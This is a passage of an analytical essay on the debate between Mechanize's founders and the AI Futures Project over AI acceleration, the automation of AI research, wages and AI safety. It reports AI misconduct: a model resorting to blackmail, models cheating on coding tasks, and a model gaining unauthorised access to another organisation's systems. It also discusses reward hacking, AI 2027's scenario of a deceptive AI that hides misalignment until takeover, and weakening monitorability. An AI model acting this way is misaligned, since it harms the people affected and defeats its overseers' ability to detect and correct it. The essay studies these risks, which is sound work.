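The founders hope for much more than cheaper goods. In their essay on inevitability, they predicted medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now alive, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) added fusion power, the reversal of ageing and mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer). They thought all of these might arrive within their lifetimes.

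Barnett bases his support for acceleration mainly on these benefits to people alive today, because he thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. If AI would greatly improve medicine, people who die while a government delays AI are victims of the delay. He puts the number of such deaths at nearly a billion for a ten-year delay.

That number looks too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or somewhat more than 600 million over a decade, and AI would not save all of them. But the argument holds with a smaller number. If AI eventually prevented only a tenth of deaths, each year of delay would still result in about six million more deaths.

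How much a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI depends on what it stops. A complete pause lasting years would postpone nearly all of them. If the founders are right that most of AI's value lies in ordinary work, Plan A's eventual ceiling would sacrifice little, because an AI as good as the best human experts could already do almost any office job. The founders would have a better case against the plan's early years, when it would ration computing power just as Erdil expects better AI to depend on a growing supply of chips.

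### Why not speed up only the safer tools?

When Barnett set out his case online, one reader asked how fast he thought AI should progress. Another suggested a compromise of speeding up scientific tools like AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down the general language models that cause most of the worry.

Barnett rejected this. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can take over many jobs. A medical discovery helps patients only if other people can develop it, manufacture it and deliver it to hospitals. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners into hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries that did not yet exist, including plants that could liquefy helium on a large scale. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI alone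 would cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease.

He also thinks developers can't make general agents harmless without making them less useful. People fear these agents because they could speed up technology so much, which is also why he wants them.

The MRI example is a good argument against expecting too much from a single narrow tool. The claim about danger is weaker. An AI that runs a helium plant does not need to design its own successor, and a company could withhold that ability or watch closely for its use without producing less helium. But the founders want AI to do every job, including AI research.

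Mechanize's launch caused a similar disagreement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, defended the company against critics because he wanted more work on specialised AI and less on general superintelligence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialised product. The founders had promised AI that could complete long tasks without clear goals, work with others and change its plans when it met obstacles. Barnett's reasons for rejecting narrow tools suggest that Ngo read the announcement correctly.

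### A presumption of liberty

Some people who accept that AI has great benefits still think society should move carefully when so much is at stake. Barnett says he can't find a case in history that clearly proved this principle right. He sees no reason to think humanity would be better off if Britain had industrialised far more slowly and under strict controls. He also argues that caution limits freedom, since a government can hold back a whole society only by regulating and coercing people who want to experiment. He would therefore make liberty the default and ask those who want restrictions to justify them. He thinks restrictions might not even improve safety, because people have mostly made technologies safer by using them and fixing what went wrong.

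Barnett believes that societies adapt to a technology as it spreads, but the reader who had asked about the right speed saw that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Britain had several generations to adapt to factories and railways. Under the growth rates that the founders hope for, a comparable change might take a few years. The history of industrialisation may be a reason to let a technology develop at its own pace, but it is a much weaker reason to speed it up.

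This objection is stronger the sooner full automation is likely to arrive. In 2025, Erdil expected to wait about two decades before AI could do all remote work, and bringing that forward by a year or two would still have left people plenty of time to prepare. But if the AI Futures Project is right that AI may outdo top experts at nearly everything by around the end of 2027, losing a year would take away most of the time left to prepare.

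Barnett would accept some slowdowns for safety, such as a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He opposes slowing AI down now because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Kokotajlo disagrees on both points. Someone who shared Barnett's preference for liberty but accepted Kokotajlo's estimates could support a delay without changing their principles.

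### Living without wages

The founders do not claim that people will keep their jobs. In *Life after work* they expected full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but they thought most people would become much richer because income can also come from investments, rent and government payments. Barnett had already made this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where he stressed that he was predicting a fall in wages, not mass starvation.

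At the launch, Besiroglu had sounded more hopeful about pay. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quoted him as saying that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in work that AI could not do. Both predictions could come true, with wages rising while AI can do only some jobs and falling once it can do them all. But people who heard only that wages would rise would have had a misleading idea of what the company was working towards.

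Barnett and colleagues compare the change to the end of child labour. Farm families once needed their children's work. As machines made those families richer, children went to school instead, and governments eventually banned most child labour. Barnett and colleagues think later generations may see adult work the same way. They also point out that public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of the economy in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%.

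The founders compare a fully automated economy to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Only citizens are eligible for most welfare benefits there, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month and retirement from the age of 50. AI, they say, would take the place of the migrant workers, and all of humanity would receive benefits as the citizens do. If the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

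The argument depends heavily on its assumption about tax revenue. The United States pays for Social Security mainly through a tax on wages, and most of its income tax also comes from wages. If wages collapsed, revenue would fall with them unless Congress taxed capital or AI far more heavily. So the payments would require a large change in the law as well as growth.

The founders expect voters to win such changes. They argue that the rich have less political influence than most people think, since the rich would otherwise have abolished progressive taxes long ago. But redistribution grew when employers needed workers, and people whose work nobody needs may have less bargaining power. The founders also call the risk that people without savings will be left destitute quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", a group that excludes most of the world's people.

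The founders propose very little to make their prediction come true. *Life after work* contains no tax, law or timetable. The Decoder reported that the team supported ideas such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) but had no concrete plan for the transition. Barnett responded that the gain in society's total wealth outweighs the harm of losing jobs. This gap is surprising because the AI Futures Project also expects most people to live on state payments, and Plan A at least names a source of money, the sale of permits for robots and computing power. The founders rely on democracies continuing to do what they have done for a century.

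### The reaction in 2025

The launch angered many people who worried about AI, partly because the founders came from Epoch AI. Epoch was known for careful public research on how fast AI was advancing, and its readers included people trying to make AI safe. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic, quoted by Dyos, thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of more powerful AI. Ngo found it jarring that people who had built evaluations as a public good were now using that work to speed AI up.

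Others objected to the goal itself. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, expected automating most labour to be a huge loss for most people and to help bring about runaway AI. The safety researcher Jan Kulveit compared the founders' aim to building superintelligence as soon as possible without a plan for alignment. He worried about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture. He thought nobody should hurry towards full automation without a sensible answer to this problem.

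Defenders of Mechanize's founders replied that the founders had not changed sides. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, recalled that they discussed AI safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration. Besiroglu told Ngo that they had not been part of the AI safety community, but Ngo still thought they had benefited enough from it for his criticism to stand. Habryka, who had hosted Erdil's 2023 debate with Kokotajlo, disagreed with Lin and quoted a recent online comment by Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, about taking AI risks seriously. Sevilla was not one of Mechanize's founders, so his comment is poor evidence of what they had led people to believe.

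Their earlier work mostly supports the defenders. Erdil was already sceptical of short timelines in 2023, long before he had a company to promote, and Barnett made his argument about wages while Epoch was publishing his work, so they probably did not invent their views to justify a business. They still have a conflict of interest, because founders who have raised money to speed AI up have less reason to look for evidence that they should stop. Both of their October 2025 essays end with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs.

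Mechanize raised $9.1 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. That August, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of the staff and license the technology. That total might include salaries and licence fees, so it does not show how much the founders stood to gain. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September that Google had completed the hiring. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too. The company continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi.

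A more serious objection than the one about money is that Mechanize's work could help automate AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explained that Google was interested because its coding agents lagged behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mechanize's founders had expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs across the economy, but what they had built so far was mainly useful for teaching AI to program, a skill AI companies also need to automate their own research. Ngo had warned in December 2024, before the company existed, that people who published tests of dangerous abilities were doing much the same things as someone trying to speed up automated AI research.

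Mowshowitz thought the disagreement depended largely on how soon superintelligence would arrive. He could see the sense in automating practical work now and enjoying the results if superintelligence was decades away, but he thought that if it was close, the same training tasks would speed its arrival and leave less time to prepare.

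## Whether AI research speeds up before the rest of the economy

Both groups expect AI to eventually do research as well as ordinary work, but they disagree about which it will take over first, and that order matters a great deal for policy.

If AI companies automate their own research first, the decisive change may happen before the public sees it. Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would come too late, so regulators would have to watch how companies use AI internally. If automation instead spreads gradually through offices, factories and hospitals, people will discover AI's faults while it is still fairly weak, and lawmakers can respond to harms they have seen. Someone who expects gradual automation has much less reason to want assessors inside AI companies.

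### Why Erdil expects the economy to change first

In his 2025 essay, Erdil gave several reasons to doubt that AI could advance rapidly by improving its own software. One was that people who expect a fast takeoff tend to think of an AI researcher's job as writing code and reasoning about experiments, which leaves out much of the work. Erdil therefore thought AI research would not be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

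Erdil also expected shortages of data and computing power to hold research back. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million artificial researchers sharing one company's chips would spend much of their time waiting. He thinks most important software improvements work only on large models, so smaller experiments might not help much. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing might stop finding such improvements, however many researchers it had.

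Another reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. On their podcast, Erdil and Barnett explained it with chess. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computing to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess, which makes them easy for machines to overtake. But nearly everyone can assemble furniture or change a plan when something goes wrong. Evolution has probably refined those abilities for a very long time, so they will be harder for machines to match.

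Erdil concluded that AI would lose much of its advantage in speed and cost as it took on more kinds of human work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation. For the more independent work that AI agents were starting to do in 2025, he put the advantage at less than tenfold. He expected AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. Supplying the chips for this would take enormous investment, and he thought progress could speed up dramatically only after AI had automated much of the economy.

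He admitted that his arguments against a software-only explosion were not very strong. If they failed, he said, he would think such an explosion about as likely as not. He gave it a 10% chance overall, which implies roughly a 20% chance that his arguments would fail.

Some of his evidence is now out of date. In early 2025, he pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude had needed about 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a human player what to do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes a more recent project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time (five to seven days) improved it by 23%. This weakens the argument that research is too messy for AI, but it does little to answer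 the argument about chips, because even a brilliant researcher needs them to run experiments.

### Why the AI Futures Project expects research to come first

AI companies are openly trying to automate their own research, and according to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they will fully succeed by 2028. They also face fewer delays than other employers. A hospital, for example, has to buy an AI system, check it and reorganise its work around it, whereas an AI company can start using a new model before outsiders can and give it far more computing power than most customers could afford.

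AI is also well suited to AI research. Forecasters usually divide this work into engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments, and research taste, which means knowing which experiments are worth running. AI is already very good at programming. In the August forecast by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results suggesting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks where researchers could check the answer.

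*AI 2027* predicts a dramatic acceleration in AI research only once AI does all of it. In 2025, the *AI 2027* team wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who think AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They all agreed that when AI automates one part of research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up only moderately. A moderate speed-up today is therefore consistent with either view, which makes the disagreement hard to settle in advance.

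The group's forecasts also allow for some of the limits Erdil describes. In August, the group changed its model to include the time needed to train a new AI after discovering a better method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland thought including data shortages would probably push the dates back a little. Halstead adjusted a quarter of his simulations so that the step from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI took at least six months, in case research involves delays the model leaves out.

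### How soon AI could replace programmers

The simplest version of the August forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues tracked the uplift minus one, the part AI adds. They assumed this part grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August 2026 and would be 20x when the Automated Coder arrived, and that the added part (uplift minus 1) was doubling every 5 months. The added part therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. If each doubling took 12 months instead, they would take about 51 months, and the date would be late 2030.

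The table gives the number of months until uplift reaches 20x under different assumptions.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 107 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 51 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 32 |

Nobody knows the current uplift precisely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as a rough lower bound because METR had measured uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study of programmers. METR thought these results were too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4x in an internal survey in April. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for all the work of AI researchers, and the group assumed the figure for coding alone would be higher.

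The growth rate depends heavily on the same Anthropic surveys, in which average reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because one of Anthropic's models had been unusually far ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the starting point more than the growth rate.

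The forecast depends less on the starting uplift than on the doubling time. If the true uplift in August was 1.5x, meaning AI was adding half as much as Kokotajlo thought, the Automated Coder would arrive only five months later. Changing the doubling time from 5 months to 12 would delay it by two and a half years.

Erdil could accept the 21-month estimate without giving up his own forecast. An AI that replaces a company's programmers still has to wait for experiments to finish, and it may be useless in a warehouse. In the November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation, about twelve years after the calculated date. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens between those dates.

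### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence about a company's internal research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI.

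According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution.

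This doubling in the pace of progress is different from the 2x coding uplift that Kokotajlo assumed in August. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to double the pace. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find more efficient methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide all the extra progress. To double the overall pace of progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before if they had provided half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they had provided two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for other uncertainties.

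Cotra then assumed that researchers' work and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better methods. In the standard economic formula, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making progress two to three times as fast on the same chips takes four to nine times as much work. Keeping up that pace takes ever more work, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She ended up with an uplift of about 10x for research work, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff had informally reported.

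If Cotra is right, the starting point in August was far too low. With an uplift of 10x and a doubling time of five months, the Automated Coder would be only five or six months away. But her estimate assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offered another explanation after METR published its assessment. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody thought that AI agents had caused that acceleration, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

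Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In April, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR accepted that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thought AI was the main reason progress was still fast a year later. METR's reasons are missing from the public version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

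METR's work also gives some support to a more gradual path. The 2x figure applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely scores on them reflected real-world ability. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. If a company has doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument must be wrong. A shortage could still appear later, and Erdil could still be right about methods that work only at large scale. Economists try to estimate the returns to software research because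 those returns determine whether, with a fixed stock of chips, each round of improvement would be faster or slower than the last.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis too. Mowshowitz also says the continued acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. If he is right, people who saw only Anthropic's products could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

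Outside tests had given Erdil some support a few months earlier. According to IFP, as of August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, while Anthropic's own results suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend. IFP also points out that even full automation of AI research might only maintain the current rate of progress if discoveries become harder to make as AI makes researchers more productive.

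### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case a sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

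This apparent start of an explosion may have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had finally managed to scale up pretraining after two years of failure. When the model that followed was ready in about March, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have applied discoveries that people had made during those two years, along with computing power it had been unable to use.

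The earlier part of the record fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models were almost three years apart. OpenAI's products improved a great deal in those years because of later stages of training, so loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same objection when he published Anthropic's loss record in December. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its pretraining has improved much faster this year, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

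### More code and faster research

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implied coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Yet METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

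If Erdil is right about bottlenecks, we should expect this gap, because researchers who get their code sooner still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. But Cotra's calculation also requires researchers' work to grow much faster than progress does, and she still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. The gap is therefore poor evidence about which path AI will take, though it is a good reason not to measure progress by the amount of code.

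### Measures that make sense on either path

A government can ask companies for better information without first deciding who is right. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the same report. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

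In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published that opinion in November, almost four months later. If research were accelerating as fast as Kokotajlo fears, that would be a long time for the public to go without a warning.

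IFP recommends that companies publish much more about how far they have automated their research. They would disclose how they divide their computing power, how often people check the AI's work, and how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. They would also report how much of their progress came from each of computing power, better methods and data. These figures would help test the rival explanations of Anthropic's acceleration. They might also help Mechanize's founders, since evidence that research was not speeding up would weaken the case for restrictions.

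IFP would let companies choose whether to publish these figures. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks, what goes wrong, and how they want their models to behave. This is much less than Plan A's total research transparency. It may be too little, because Anthropic withheld the evidence METR found most useful even after inviting METR in. IFP thinks the commercial concerns are manageable because the leading companies probably already know most of the general technical facts about one another's methods. It would accept companies disclosing the most sensitive details only to the government.

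The government would also need staff who can understand what companies tell it. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. These staff would be useful even if AI research never sped up, because the government needs to understand cyberattacks and other dangers from AI.

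Narayanan and Kapoor support much of this, although they doubt that automated research will lead to superintelligence. In a joint statement in Asterisk, they and the *AI 2027* team called for independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that AI's spread through the economy is generally good. Mechanize's founders did not sign the statement, but its favorable view of wider AI use is close to theirs.

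IFP also proposes agreeing in advance on what would justify a slowdown. Experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have to consider moving staff and computing power into safety work or products for customers. If Erdil is right about the bottlenecks, companies might not reach the thresholds for many years, and the policy would place little burden on them until then. If Kokotajlo is right, companies could reach the thresholds within months, and regulators would need access to their internal figures to find out.

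## Whether AI can be made safe by trial and correction

Mechanize's founders expect people to make AI safer the way they made earlier machines safer, by using it and fixing what goes wrong, so they think a slowdown would delay the fixes as well as the benefits. The AI Futures Project fears that a single failure could leave a misaligned AI in control, and that nobody could then correct it. This disagreement is about AI taking control against people's will, though people might also lose influence peacefully as AI takes over their work.

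The speed of AI research determines how much time developers have to find and correct mistakes. But someone who expects slow progress could still doubt that correcting weak systems teaches developers how to control strong ones.

### The founders' case

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to answer critics who said their work would destroy the world. They found no single text that unites people who worry about AI safety, so they responded to the closest one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI trained by anything like today's methods will almost certainly want things very different from what people want, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of getting them.

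Members of the AI Futures Project are much less certain of misalignment, so the essay is not a reply to them. In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland said he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. A reader could agree with the whole essay, lower their odds of misalignment from near certainty to 30%, and still want Plan A.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, but it would have been hard to predict that they would love ice cream. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network so that its output scores better. Yudkowsky and Soares think the motives this gives an AI are just as hard to predict.

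Barnett and colleagues consider this a bad comparison. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent changes every number in the network directly, so they think it is more like how a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

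On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay doubted that developers have such fine control. Gradient descent does adjust every number in the network, but developers steer it with a fairly simple score and a standard update rule rather than choosing the numbers directly. The reader thought DNA might even have finer control over the brain, because it specifies how the brain learns.

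Another reader mentioned a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, which earned rewards but was not what they wanted. The founders may well be right that AI learns what developers train it to do, but this makes AI safe only if developers reward the right things, which becomes harder as AI takes on work that people cannot easily check.

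### Human faults

Yudkowsky and Soares cite several examples of AI behaving badly as signs of alien drives. One of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail, another regularly cheated on programming tasks, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The founders answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human faults, and that most conversations with chatbots contain none of them.

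S.K., who annotated the essay paragraph by paragraph on the forum LessWrong, thought some of the behaviour really was alien. For example, one version of ChatGPT had developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online. Even if the founders are right on this point, that would not show that AI is safe. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

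The founders also object to treating good behaviour as a possible disguise. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They are right to warn against suspicion that no evidence could remove. But people trust the colleague partly because they have long experience of others who could have poisoned an office and did not, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could have taken over the world. Developers also train AI to seem friendly, so its friendliness is weaker evidence than a colleague's.

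### Power in degrees

Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a middle range between helpless and unstoppable, where people can observe problems and correct them. They compare this range to Microsoft's position, since the company would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They make the same argument about genetically engineering people to be smarter. After many generations the engineered people could easily defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to notice problems before then.

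They add that this method has already made cars, planes and electricity safer. They say it also made OpenAI's language models much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, without needing a general solution to alignment.

This is good evidence that developers can fix faults they can see. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about faults that an AI might not show until correction is impossible. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before AI is able to defeat humanity, but the methods have to work afterwards, "on the first try", because an AI that tried to kill everyone then would succeed.

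The argument does not depend on the sharp line that the founders question. However gradually AI gains power, there will be a first time when some system could win a fight against people, and nobody will have tested a system in that position. Gradual progress would let engineers study slightly weaker systems, but how much they learned would depend on whether those systems revealed their faults. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well while it was too weak to win. S.K. makes a similar point about today's models, which could not survive without people and so would gain nothing by destroying them.

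The founders could reply that hiding takes skill. If AI improves slowly, some misaligned systems will be bad at pretending to be aligned or will act too soon, and developers will catch them. Even in *AI 2027*, the staff find evidence against their AI while they can still stop it. Trial and correction therefore depends heavily on how long AI systems are capable enough to attempt deception but not skilled enough to hide it reliably.

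Lifland told AXRP that his median time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, with a 20% chance of ten years or more. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a version of its most capable model, on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. At that pace, developers would have about ten rounds of correction in two years and about fifty in ten years.

But they often need longer than ten weeks to find out what went wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one of the company's models gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in January, and the company did not discover this until August, when it had already released newer models. If AI were improving five times as fast, a seven-month delay would cover as much progress as three years do now.

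The AI Futures Project also relies on trial and correction, as its reply to Krier made clear. Unlike Mechanize's founders, it thinks competing companies will not leave enough time for this process.

Guive Assadi, now head of Mechanize, has argued that even AIs with their own aims would have a reason not to turn against people. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, summarised the argument to Lifland. Many AIs with different aims would need to trade with one another, and each would expect better AIs to come along later. If they killed obsolete people and took their property, they might suffer the same fate once they became obsolete themselves. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so AIs would not always have better successors to fear. He also thought that a fast takeoff might leave very few AIs or people able to decide the future. Assadi's argument is much more persuasive if Erdil is right that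 progress will be gradual.

### How *AI 2027* arrives at a misaligned AI

Lifland explained to AXRP how misalignment develops in the scenario. The early models are too weak for misalignment to matter much. Then training rewards answers that sound good, so the models learn to flatter people, though not necessarily with any intent to deceive them. Later models pursue outcomes their developers did not intend. The company notices and tries to train this out of them, but does not quite succeed. By the end, the AI is actively working out how to deceive people.

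The scenario's AI starts with several competing drives and thinks about how to reconcile them, much as a person doing philosophy might. It settles on goals that would help with almost any other aim, such as gaining power. Lifland recalled that the team had given this outcome only a 10% or 20% chance. He said any specific prediction about an AI's goals was unlikely to come true.

In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI stays with its developer instead of trying to escape. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would have little computing power. It might also get caught, which would turn people against it. By staying, it can shape its successor and eventually advise both the company and the government.

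Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, although the AI does not kill people until 2030. Life would seem fairly normal for most of the time in between. Anyone who waited for visible harm before correcting the AI would be more than two years too late.

S.K. pointed out that the fictional company also improves its AI through trial and correction. It builds several generations of models but misses the misalignment in one of them, partly because researchers cannot read the model's reasoning. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledged that the first AIs to automate research might still reason mostly in readable English, which they said would make their story much more optimistic.

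Companies can still use their models' written reasoning to look for trouble, but it may become less useful. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation.)

The scenario shows how misalignment could lead to a takeover, but it is not evidence that AI will be misaligned. Lifland said the team chose that outcome mostly because it was their median view when they started. The team has mathematical models of how fast AI will improve but nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland would like to build a model of alignment that starts with the goals a training process might produce and estimates how well developers could select among them, but he doubts it would be useful until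 someone finds a good way to estimate the chance that an AI is misaligned.

### Which claims can evidence test?

The founders call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable because no behaviour by today's AI seems able to count against it. They say Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's bad behaviour as support for the theory, but say that a model that behaves well may only be playing a role. According to the founders, Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and only said afterwards that their theory had always allowed for it.

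A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that logical arguments also count, and that if people can already describe how a clever AI might deceive its trainers, they have reason enough to worry that a future one will. But being able to describe deception shows only that it is possible. Its likelihood depends on how training works, which researchers can study in existing models.

The charge is fair to the extent that Yudkowsky and Soares would change their minds only after seeing a superintelligence. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, which describes earlier stages that people could look for. If companies automated their research with AI whose reasoning people can read and which behaves the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, the scenario's account of misalignment would look doubtful well before superintelligence arrived.

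The founders expect correction to keep working as AI becomes more powerful than people, and no test available today can settle that either. They can count every fault that a company catches and fixes as a success, but faults that nobody catches do not appear in the evidence. They name no result that would change their minds, but their essay implies that newer models should generally behave better and that serious failures should stay rare. Events in 2026 bear on both predictions.

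### The incidents of 2026

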